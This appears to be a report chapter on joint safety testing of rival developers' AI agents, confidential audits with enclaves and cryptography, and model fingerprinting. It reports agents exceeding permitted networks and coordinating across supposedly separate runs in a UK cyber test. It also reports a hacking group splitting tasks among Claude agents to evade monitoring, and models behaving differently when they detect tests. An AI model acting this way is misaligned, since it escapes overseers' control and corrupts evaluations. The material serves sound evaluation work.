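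Even an honest agent may fall slightly short of what a contract assumes about it, and under the standard definition the other agent's guarantee then lapses completely. Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts in which a small deviation weakens the guarantee only a little. This works for quantities such as distance or time, where engineers can measure the deviation, but there is no such measure yet for how far a sentence departs from what a contract assumes. Bensalem and colleagues also note that every probability must be estimated again after a model update.

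A contract also commits everyone to one convention in advance, whereas reference agents would let a regulator postpone that choice. Li and colleagues object that choosing early may exclude better designs not yet thought of. Their objection is stronger for haggling, where nobody yet knows which habits serve shoppers best, than for payments, where companies must already agree on what a signature authorises before money can move. Companies could therefore adopt contracts for checkout first and use reference agents to test how their agents negotiate.

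## Who tests models from several developers together?

Academic researchers and small testing companies such as Andon Labs run most of the tests in which models from different developers interact. The leading developers have tested each other's models, but those tests don't show how the models behave together. If OpenAI's staff question a Claude model about a thousand sales, they learn how Claude answers their questions. To find out whether a Claude agent and an OpenAI agent will interpret "authorised" differently, someone has to put both in the same sale and check what the shop charges.

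### What did OpenAI and Anthropic find in each other's models?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results together that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface and compared them with four of its own models. The Claude models were the best at following a deployer's instructions when a user tried to override those instructions, but they were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. On questions meant to expose invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more facts. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rates of scheming, or covertly working against instructions.

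Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models covered misuse, flattery of users, sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more readily helped with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI valued the unfamiliar scenarios that Anthropic brought, such as tests of whistleblowing. But in OpenAI's tests, Claude did not deal with an OpenAI agent that had its own principal. In some multi-turn tests, human testers had developed the user's lines against particular models, and OpenAI then replayed the same lines to every other model. The scripted user could not react to what Claude wrote, whereas a shopper's agent would.

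Anthropic later released Petri, which its *Alignment Science Blog* describes as a tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. If a Claude agent plays a customer for an OpenAI model, the two exchange messages, which is closer to a joint test. However, the Claude agent's task is to draw out bad behaviour, not to get a good price for somebody, so the test provides little evidence of how Claude would act as a real customer's agent.

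### What came of the 2026 talks?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a more formal exchange, which The Information reported in September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have searched the other's models for weaknesses and dangers. Each would have had access through the ordinary interface to models already on sale, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

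Accounts of the outcome differ. On 21 September, *'Dogs and Cats Living Together' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) described the companies as close to signing. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that they had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on The AI Daily Brief's summary of the reporting, but his version fits The Information's headline better. No results from a second exchange seem to have appeared by early December. Even a signed deal would probably have repeated the 2025 design, because the reported terms gave each company access to the other's models but included nothing about running the two companies' agents together.

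OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had also discussed creating an industry standards body. Neither account mentions a test in which the companies' agents would interact. A standards body could still make such a test easier to organise. After the 2025 exchange, OpenAI concluded that more standardised testing software would simplify future rounds.

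Elon Musk wants rival companies to review one another's most advanced models before release, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in July in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. That would cover the unreleased models that the OpenAI–Anthropic plan left out. But reviewers who examine one new model at a time would still miss how it interacts with another company's model.

### Do government testers and outside auditors let agents meet?

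Government institutes have worked together to test AI agents. In 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes divided up tests on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Each agent worked on its tasks alone, so the tests did not cover interactions between agents from different developers.

A more recent evaluation may have brought agents together by accident. The UK AI Security Institute began a routine cybersecurity test on 25 July 2026 with models from OpenAI and another developer. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI reports that some went beyond the permitted networks. Two of the 19 such events involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved the other developer's models.

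Anderson describes what is probably the same evaluation. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories, using GitHub accounts that other agents had created. The runs were supposed to be separate. Neither description establishes that agents from different developers made contact. An institute that tests several companies' models at once would need to check for contact between runs, because it could also distort the results for each individual model.

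The newest outside testers will be auditors. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have each agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By then, each company should also have an internal safety team and a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date.

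These pledges are voluntary, set no deadline for the audits, and don't require anyone to test one company's agents with another's. An auditor hired by two of the companies would be in a good position to run such a test, but both clients would have to agree. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models were used in several of the bargaining and pricing experiments, are not among the six.

### Where could agents meet in a shared test?

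Joint testing is easiest to make compulsory in a marketplace, which can require it in its membership terms, as under the Gradient Institute's federated governance. The requirement would be a condition of trading there, not a law. Reid and colleagues identify gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, but they make no policy recommendations.

A marketplace's operator would have the access needed to test different developers' agents together. European exchanges, similarly, must give trading firms a test environment. But the operator's interests may differ from its customers'. It would want to catch agents that charge cards without permission, because those sales lead to complaints and refunds. If it earns a percentage of each sale, it has less reason to look for sellers' agents that keep prices high.

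Publicly funded arenas could test for such problems without depending on sales. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has a programme called Scaling Trust on how agents can coordinate securely for people who have no reason to trust one another. It includes an arena where teams can test their agents against others, including hostile ones. The programme could provide better tools and a place to test agents together, but developers would still have to enter the agents their customers use.

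The Concordia contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference shows how such a test could be run. It used Concordia, Google DeepMind's software for simulating social situations in text. Contestants submitted agents, which the organisers placed in situations such as haggling and collective action with partners the contestants had not chosen. Contestants wrote the software that surrounds a language model but did not supply their own models. The contest therefore tested how well different agent designs worked with unfamiliar partners, but not how well different developers' models did.

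In Vending-Bench Arena, models from rival developers compete with each other. The benchmark can show that two models tend to form a cartel, but because Andon Labs supplies the business and the instructions, it can't show whether a particular shop's agent will misunderstand a particular customer's agent.

### What would a useful joint test need?

A joint test has to distinguish failures caused by a weak agent from failures caused by a bad combination of agents. Suppose two shoppers' agents, A and B, each buy from two shops' agents, C and D, and all four come from different developers. The table uses invented numbers to show how often the shop charges the wrong amount in each pairing.

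| | Shop's agent C | Shop's agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper's agent A | 1% | 1% |
| Shopper's agent B | 1% | 9% |

If the organiser ran only B with D, it would find a 9% failure rate without knowing which agent was careless. The other three pairs show that B does well with C, and D does well with A, so the problem lies in the combination. The size of the interaction effect is

*r*(B, D) − *r*(B, C) − *r*(A, D) + *r*(A, C) = 9 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 8 percentage points,

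where *r* is the failure rate of a pair. With 200 sales per pair, the margin of error is about 5 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. B's developer and D's developer would then both have a reason to look at the transcripts, and a change to either agent might fix the problem.

Each developer should enter the version of its agent that customers use. For the 2025 exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models, such as filters, because they would have interfered with the tests. That makes sense when testing what a model tends to do, but the other party in a real sale is affected by the safeguards too. A filter that silently blocks one message mid-negotiation could itself cause a misunderstanding. The organiser also needs to record exactly which version took part.

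Developers can supply the models, but the real instructions have to come from deployers. The most realistic test would have a shop enter its own agent with its real floor price and delivery rules, but most shops will not want to do that where competitors can watch. An organiser could instead write instructions for a range of invented shops, some generous and some strict, and ask real shops whether the instructions are plausible. This would still miss instructions that only one shop uses.

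How long a test should run depends on the failure being tested for. One sale is enough to reveal a wrong charge, but Lee's pricing agents needed about 30 rounds to settle on their prices. Anderson points out that tests of single agents can't show how a larger group would evolve. Some behaviour returns after an interruption, as when OpenAI's agents rebuilt the message board that the company had unknowingly cleared. A test of a market should therefore continue well after prices stop moving, and the organiser should disturb it at least once, for example by replacing a seller.

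The organiser of a joint test should record all the agents' messages, tool calls and payments on one timeline, because an attack can be split among several agents. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had evaded the company's monitoring by dividing a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that follow each agent separately fail against this tactic. The organiser should also record each principal's private limit, because without it a reviewer can't tell a bad bargain from an ordinary sale.

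Each developer needs the full transcripts of its own agent's failures to fix them. Deployers mainly need to know which combinations of agents fail and how often. Publishing everything immediately would help attackers, because a transcript of a successful manipulation shows how to repeat it. Software companies already deal with this by fixing a flaw before they publish the details. Joint tests could follow the same order, with a fixed publication deadline so that a developer couldn't keep a bad result private indefinitely.

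### What stands in the way?

Ehsan argues that a company that lets a rival test its model reveals the model's abilities, safeguards and weaknesses. The rival could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. These objections to privileged access are serious, but they are weaker against the reported 2026 plan, which would have given each company the kind of access that paying customers have and a promise not to keep data. An independent organiser could reduce the exposure further by showing each developer only its own agent's side of a conversation. Special hardware may also be able to hide the models during a test.

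Companies disagree more about how much legal protection safety cooperation needs than about cooperation itself. Lehane told reporters that OpenAI saw no need for an exemption from competition law, citing the airline industry as a precedent. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption. According to Claims Journal, it would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract their data. In September, the proposal had little chance of passing Congress before the end of the year.

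That list may not cover a test of whether shopping agents misread each other or keep prices high. Pricing tests are also the most sensitive kind under competition law, because participants might learn how their rivals set prices. Using invented shops would avoid most of this problem, since the prices would not belong to any real business. An independent organiser could also stop participants from exchanging anything beyond the agreed results.

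Competition could also suffer if the two leading companies certified each other. Ehsan warns that this could keep smaller companies out without improving safety much, and Parekh dismisses the talks as theatre and, at best, an attempt to create a duopoly. An arena open to every developer would address much of this criticism. It could include open-weight models without their developers' permission, because anyone can run them.

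A bad result can also embarrass a company, and Musk has argued that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. Ehsan adds that the first company to join a voluntary scheme acquires a written record of known risks, which companies outside the scheme don't have. A rule that applied to everyone would remove that disadvantage. The 2025 exchange shows that some companies will accept unflattering publicity without such a rule. The timing made this easier for OpenAI, which had already launched GPT-5 when it published the results and could describe improvements over the models Anthropic had criticised.

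Cost is a weaker objection, at least for short sales. Six agents that each buy from and sell to the other five form 6 × 5 = 30 combinations, and 200 sales for each makes 6,000. If one sale costs 50 cents in computing, the total is $3,000. Zhu, Sun and colleagues ran more than three times as many negotiations for their bargaining study. Testing for rare failures would cost much more. Ruling out a one-in-10,000 failure takes roughly 30,000 clean runs per combination, or 900,000 sales costing $450,000 in total. The tester would have to repeat much of this after every important update. Large developers could easily afford that, but smaller ones would need a subsidy or a cheaper test.

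The hardest obstacle is that a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. OpenAI came across a mild case in 2025, when it told Claude Sonnet 4 to answer wrong passwords with a fixed phrase and then sent a message that tried to extract the instructions. Sonnet treated the whole set-up as a possible trick and gave neither the instructions nor the required phrase. In a joint test, one agent could affect the other's behaviour by writing, for example, that the shop didn't seem real. Models that recognise tests more easily might also look safer than their rivals without being so.

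An organiser can check whether realism changes agents' behaviour by running the same sale in more and less realistic versions. If agents lie about rival buyers in 10% of obviously artificial sales and 30% of realistic ones, the artificial test understates how often they lie. Real trades would provide even more convincing evidence, and Anthropic's Project Deal shows that they are possible on a small scale. But agents with access to real systems can do damage, as the British cybersecurity test showed, so small purchases with a fixed spending limit are a much better place to start than hacking exercises or large contracts.

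## Can rival models be audited together without being revealed?

Some processors can keep their contents secret even from their owners, and an auditor could use them to run two rivals' models in one test without seeing either model's weights. Google DeepMind has let outside evaluators test one of its models on such processors, but no trial with two developers' models seems to have taken place by early December 2026. Attacks published in 2025 also showed that people with physical access to these processors can break the protection.

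Suppose developer A's model powers a shopper's agent, developer B's model powers a shop's agent, and an auditor wants to know how often the shop charges the wrong amount. The auditor could connect the two models through their ordinary interfaces without seeing their weights. But each developer's servers would receive the auditor's test questions and everything the rival's agent wrote, and that text could accidentally end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models.

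The auditor could avoid the leak by running copies of both models on its own computers, but developers rarely allow this. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that stolen weights could threaten national security.

### How would a confidential joint test work?

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read. The chip creates a key when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe a test involving one developer and one evaluator. A second developer could join in much the same way.

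The three parties first agree on the program that will run the test. It gives the agents their instructions, passes messages between them, counts the wrong charges and deletes everything else. All three need to read this program, because an enclave does not stop a program from sending out the secrets it holds. A developer may not want to show the code that runs its model, so Trask and colleagues let each party black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data anywhere, such as matrix arithmetic. The parties must trust this software and the list of approved functions, but not one another's hidden code.

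One party then rents a machine and starts the enclave. Before anyone uploads a secret, each party uses *remote attestation* to check which program is running. The chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Each party sends the enclave a new random number *r* and receives a signed report. It continues only if

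the signature is valid, the report contains *r*, and the reported hashes equal *H*(agreed software).

The random number shows that the report is new. To find out what the hashes should be, a party can build the software from its public source code or have someone it trusts do so. The signature's reliability depends on the chip maker's certificate, so everyone has to trust the chip maker and assume that it isn't colluding with the company that runs the machine. The party that rented the machine gets no special power except to switch the enclave off.

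The signed report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The developers use it to encrypt their weights and the auditor uses it to encrypt the test questions, so only this enclave can read them. The agents then negotiate inside the enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design that runs the model and the audit code in a sandbox, which keeps malicious code in either from tampering with the result. The auditor still has to trust each developer to load the model it promised. The enclave can publish a hash of the weights, but a hash doesn't show that customers use the same model.

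At the end, the program releases only the agreed results. A result with *N* possible values can reveal at most log₂ *N* bits. The number of wrong charges in 200 sales has 201 possible values, so it reveals fewer than eight bits. That is far too little to reconstruct a model with 8 billion parameters, whose weights take up 128 billion bits at 16 bits each. Each further run can reveal almost eight more bits, so the parties should also agree on how many runs to allow.

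Transcripts reveal much more. Developers need them to fix failures, but a transcript of a failed sale shows developer B the auditor's scenario and what A's agent wrote. The enclave can enforce any rule about who sees what, but the parties have to choose the rule. They could release only the transcripts of failed sales and never use those scenarios again. If nine of 200 sales failed, the auditor would have to replace nine scenarios.

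### Could cryptography replace the protected hardware?

Three cryptographic methods do not rely on a chip to keep data secret, but they are much slower. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use secure multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption or both. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares recent proof systems, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measures the overhead of enclaves. The table gives a result for each method. The tests used different hardware and assumptions, so only large differences between the results are meaningful.

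| Method | What stays hidden | Model size (parameters) | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Weights and test questions | 7 to 70 billion | Less than 10% lower throughput |
| Secure multi-party computation | Weights and test questions | 7 billion | 164 seconds per token |
| Homomorphic encryption | Test questions; the weights stay with the developer | 7 to 13 billion | 52 seconds per token in batches of 32, about 28 minutes for a single query |
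| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights only | 401 billion | About 9 seconds per checked token |

*Secure multi-party computation* splits every secret number into random-looking shares and gives them to different parties. A floor price of $55 could become 812 and −757, neither of which reveals the price alone. The parties compute with their shares and combine only the final result. They can add shared numbers without talking to each other, but other steps in a language model require many rounds of messages.

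The figure of 164 seconds comes from the PUMA system, which relies on three parties that don't collude. At that speed, a sale in which the two agents write 500 tokens (short pieces of text) takes about 23 hours, and 200 sales run one after another take 190 days. A faster system, SIGMA, needs 23 to 38 seconds per token but also 255 to 419 gigabytes of specially prepared keys for each query. Das and colleagues project that a model with 70 billion parameters would take between two minutes and several hours per token, depending on the method. They also note that most systems assume the parties follow the procedure and only try to see each other's private data. Rivals might not accept that assumption, and protection against active cheating requires considerably more computing resources.

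*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The auditor could encrypt a message from A's agent and send it to developer B, which would run its model on the encrypted text and return an encrypted reply. B would learn the messages' approximate length but not their content, and its weights would never leave its own machines. However, the encryption does not prove that B ran the model it promised. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues ran all 32 layers of Meta's Llama 3 8B this way on a single graphics processor (GPU), so the method no longer requires a cluster for a small model. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that both homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation require the model's provider to run the protocol, so an auditor cannot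 use them on an unwilling developer.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. It can then prove that a particular reply came from those weights. This would catch a developer that switched models. However, the developer would still see the auditor's questions, because it runs the model.

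These proofs now take much less time to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites a time of 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a different system, zkLLM, to prove one inference by the same model. The 2026 paper also offers a proof that takes milliseconds but reveals some of the weights.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) then introduced FlashProve in November. It works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, FlashProve processes about 111 tokens a second on one GPU, but by default each proof covers 1,024 tokens and checks only the last step, so it checks about one token every nine seconds. A looser option checks every token of a reply. Pogorelec (2026), in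 *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves a complete 4,096-token sequence from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

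FlashProve and Sable both prove the output of a modified model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary model arithmetic can give slightly different results from one run to the next. FlashProve's version chose a different next token than the 16-bit model did 6.8% of the time on one set of text and 9.4% on another. A few different words could change the outcome of a negotiation, so a proof about the modified model would be most useful if customers used that version too.

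Enclaves are currently the only method of hiding both the models and the questions that is fast enough for a joint test with thousands of sales. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the enclave reduced speed by about 10%, from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens a second. The prototype was far slower than an ordinary GPU, which produced 202 tokens a second, mainly because it ran on general-purpose processors.

### What have real trials shown?

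*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an enclave test that the non-profit OpenMined tried in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Neither side risked a real secret, because the old, public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's test questions. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes. The transfer and computing took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on the test and approving the code.

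*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first trial with real secrets in August 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing non-profit, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from the industry group MLCommons about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model on its own private questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the replies.

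The trial fell short of the full design. Removing Google's proprietary functions from the code that runs Gemini would have taken too much engineering, so nobody could inspect all of it, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash. Google supplied the model, ran the cloud that hosted the enclave, and signed and verified the attestation reports. An evaluator may trust Google that far, but a competing developer probably would not if asked to upload its own weights.

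The evaluators in both trials had only black-box access, but an enclave could also support white-box tests. The agreed program could record the shop model's internal activity when it charges the wrong amount, apply a measurement the auditor chose, and release only the score. The auditor could then look for the cause of a failure without holding the weights. However, the auditor would still need to know something about how the model is built, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list hiding a model's architecture from an outside researcher as unfinished work.

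Enclaves are already in use for other purposes. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that tests medical AI models on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. Google Cloud (2026) has worked with Apple to run Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes users' AI requests confidentially, on Google's servers. Ten consultants from NCC Group (2025) spent 100 working days reviewing a similar Google service, Private AI Compute, though the review left out the underlying AMD-based platform. Enclaves can therefore handle commercial workloads, but none of these services has to keep two rival developers' models secret from each other.

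Model size is another obstacle. The Gemini trial used a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes even at eight bits per parameter, which would take at least 13 such GPUs. Trask and colleagues name large clusters of protected GPUs as their next goal, and the 2024 trial's organisers warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about a model. Two developers could also put their models in separate enclaves that verify each other and exchange encrypted messages. But a developer that kept its enclave in its own building would have physical access to a machine that holds its rival's messages.

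### How could the protection fail?

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, this attack can extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves if the attacker has physical access to the machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers took attestation keys from fully updated machines, and that such keys also undermine the protection on Nvidia's GPUs. An attacker with a stolen key could make an unprotected machine pass remote attestation. The developers would then upload their weights to a computer the attacker can read.

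Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks, as they had said about two similar attacks shortly before. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat that enclaves should protect against. He is right in the case of a joint audit, because the enclave is supposed to keep out even the company that hosts the machine. The developers could make an attack much harder by using a data centre that neither of them controls, guarding the machines during the test, and accepting attestation reports only from chips they have identified in advance. They would then be relying partly on trust in the data centre and its guards instead of on a purely technical guarantee.

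Only the chip maker can rebuild the chip's lowest layer of software from source code and check it. Trask and colleagues reply that this software is the same for every customer, so the operator of a machine cannot change it to target one victim. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' enclaves, so that each party can choose which result to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. If each of two enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being broken, the chance that both are broken is 0.25%, but the chance that at least one leaks the weights is almost 10%. The TEE.fail attack worked against both Intel and AMD, so such failures may not be independent.

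Even a perfectly secret audit wouldn't prove that customers get the audited model. Schnabl and colleagues address this by publishing the audit result and a hash of the weights in a public log. The developer then serves the model from an enclave that loads only weights with that hash, and each reply comes with a signed record linking it to the audit. A zero-knowledge proof could establish a similar link without an enclave.

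The protocol allows a developer to audit a compressed version of a model and deploy the full one, which makes the match less exact. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, the compressed Llama model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. A compressed agent could misread "authorised" in cases where the full version would not. The signed record would have to cover the shop's instructions to its agent as well as the weights.

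## Can anyone tell which model and developer lie behind an unknown agent?

Nobody can reliably tell which model an unknown agent runs unless its deployer cooperates. Tests that infer the model from its answers do well in experiments, but they work best when the tester has a complete list of candidate models and nobody is trying to fool the tester. Digital signatures can show which company operates an agent, but they usually give no information about the model.

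Suppose the bicycle shop receives a message offering $60. The shop may want to know who the buyer is, whether a person or an agent wrote the message, and, if it was an agent, which model it runs on. Answering one of these questions rarely answers the others. The shop could have the buyer's name and card details without realising that she had sent an agent, or it could recognise Claude's style without knowing who the buyer was.

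| Evidence | Agent or person? | Principal | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string (a label that a browser sends with each request) | Yes, if the label is honest | No | Rarely |
| Signed web request | Yes, if the operator signs only agents' requests | No, only the operator | No |
| Signed payment mandate | Yes, if it names an agent's key | Partly: some user approved the purchase | No |
| Model fingerprint | Often | No | A probable answer |
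| Attestation from an enclave | Yes | No | Yes, if it covers the weights |

### What does a signature prove?

Any program can send another program's user-agent string, so the string is reliable only if the sender is honest. Signed web requests fix this by using HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 internet standard that a scheme called Web Bot Auth applies to automated visitors.

The company that operates the shopper's agent first publishes a public key at its own web address and keeps the matching private key secret. When the agent contacts the shop, its software signs a short text *m* that contains the shop's address, the time of signing and an expiry time, perhaps one minute later. The shop fetches the public key *K* and accepts the signature *σ* only if

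*σ* is valid for *m* under *K*, *m* names this shop, and signing time ≤ now ≤ expiry time.

A valid signature proves that somebody with the company's private key signed a request to this shop within that minute. It does not prove that an AI made the request, because an employee could use the same key. The signature need not cover the body of the message, so the $60 offer may be unsigned. The company could also replace one developer's model with another's, and its signatures would still be valid.

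Payment firms add a check on the company behind the key. These "know your agent" schemes are named after banks' "know your customer" checks. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses signed requests to show shops that an agent belongs to an operator Visa has approved. A shop that has never heard of the operator can rely on Visa's judgement. Shikiar, writing for the World Economic Forum, wants every agent to have lasting proof of what it is and who deployed it, limits set by a person, and a way for that person to withdraw authority at any time. Proof of what an agent is could include its model, but he doesn't list the model among his requirements.

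In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues made a broader proposal to give each *instance* of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as each aircraft has its own registration. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information such as its safety certificates or whom to contact if it malfunctions. The record could also name the model and its developer, but someone would have to vouch for its accuracy. The enclave records used in confidential audits could provide that assurance if deployers were willing to run their agents in enclaves. Reid and colleagues still count agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure on which other safety measures depend.

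### How does fingerprinting work?

*Model fingerprinting* means using patterns in outputs to infer which model produced them, so it doesn't need the deployer's help. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese introduced an early system, LLMmap, in 2024. It sent an application a few chosen questions, including malformed text and requests that a model might refuse, and a classifier matched the replies to known models. With eight questions, it distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, even when the applications had different hidden instructions. Developers have since replaced most of those models.

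Ordinary answers also contain clues about which model wrote them. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source model correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

Testers can also compare output statistics. Suppose a tester asks for a number from 1 to 10 a hundred times, and one model answers "7" about 70 times while another does so about 40 times. Chance would rarely move either count by more than ten, so an agent that answers "7" 68 times is probably not running the second model. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a more general version of this test on companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. At 11 of 31 services, the answers differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had released. Those services could have been using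 a compressed model, different settings or a different model.

A paying API customer can easily repeat a question a hundred times, but doing so during a bicycle sale would look suspicious. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) points out that asking more questions makes a test more accurate but also more expensive. Testers therefore look for questions that each reveal more about the model. *KBF* (2026) fingerprints a model by the limits of its knowledge, since two models that both answer easy questions correctly may fail on different obscure ones.

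Newer work also identifies models from what agents do. In *AgentTrace* (2026), the auditor sends a probe, records each tool call and its result, including the type of any error, and infers the model from several of these records. The auditor doesn't need to see the model's reasoning. *AgentProv* (2026) similarly probes tool use to audit companies that sell access to models for agents. A shop visited by an agent would see only the part of the record that covers calls to the shop's own systems.

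The shop doesn't always need the model's name. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) separates naming the underlying model from checking whether two conversations come from the same hidden configuration, meaning the same model with the same instructions. A "detective" agent steers both conversations onto chosen topics so that differences in subject matter don't obscure the comparison. A shop that had lost money to a fraudulent agent could use this method to check whether a new visitor was probably the same agent, even if the shop had never seen its instructions.

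### What can throw a fingerprint off?

Hidden instructions change the answers a tester sees. A shop's agent that may discuss only bicycles will refuse most of a tester's questions, whichever model it runs. *AdaptPrint* (2026) therefore defines a fingerprint as a function of both the model and its configuration, which includes the instructions and the settings that control randomness. Filters around the model can also block a question or a reply. A classifier has to learn what stays the same across configurations, but a deployer can always write instructions unlike any in the classifier's training data.

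Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) causes a deeper problem because it alters the model itself. If a company fine-tunes one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models until it writes quite differently, either company could reasonably be called the developer. Developers can prepare for this by training a model to give a fixed reply to a secret phrase, as Xu and colleagues did in 2024. If the reply survives later training, the developer can recognise its own model in somebody else's product, but a shop that doesn't know the phrase can't use this method.

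*AdaptPrint* assumes that the model stays the same during the short test. That is reasonable for model updates, which usually come weeks apart, but many services choose a model for each message, based on which seems good or cheap enough. If a service sends a random 5% of messages to a second model, there is a 60% chance that none of ten questions will reach it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). A tester needs 59 questions for a 95% chance of reaching it, and may then have to spot a single odd answer among the 59.

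Deliberate disguise is even harder to rule out. Companies that sell access to a cheap model under an expensive model's name have a reason to fool fingerprinting tests, and *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* warns that they can. A company that knew the test questions could, for example, send only those to the expensive model. Rewording seems to be a weaker disguise. Sun and colleagues found that their classifier could still recognise the source of many texts after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised them.

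### Why can an accurate test be wrong most of the time?

Suppose a shop wants to spot agents that run one particular model, which 2% of visiting agents use. The test detects that model 95% of the time and wrongly reports it for 5% of other agents. Among 10,000 agents, 200 run the model and the test flags 190 of them. It also flags 490 of the other 9,800. The chance that a flagged agent really runs the model is

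190 / (190 + 490) ≈ 28%.

A shop that turned away every flagged agent would lose 490 harmless customers to stop the 190 that run the model. A negative result is much more informative, because only 10 of the 9,320 agents that pass run the model. A positive result would be right 90% of the time only if the test wrongly flagged no more than about 0.2% of other agents.

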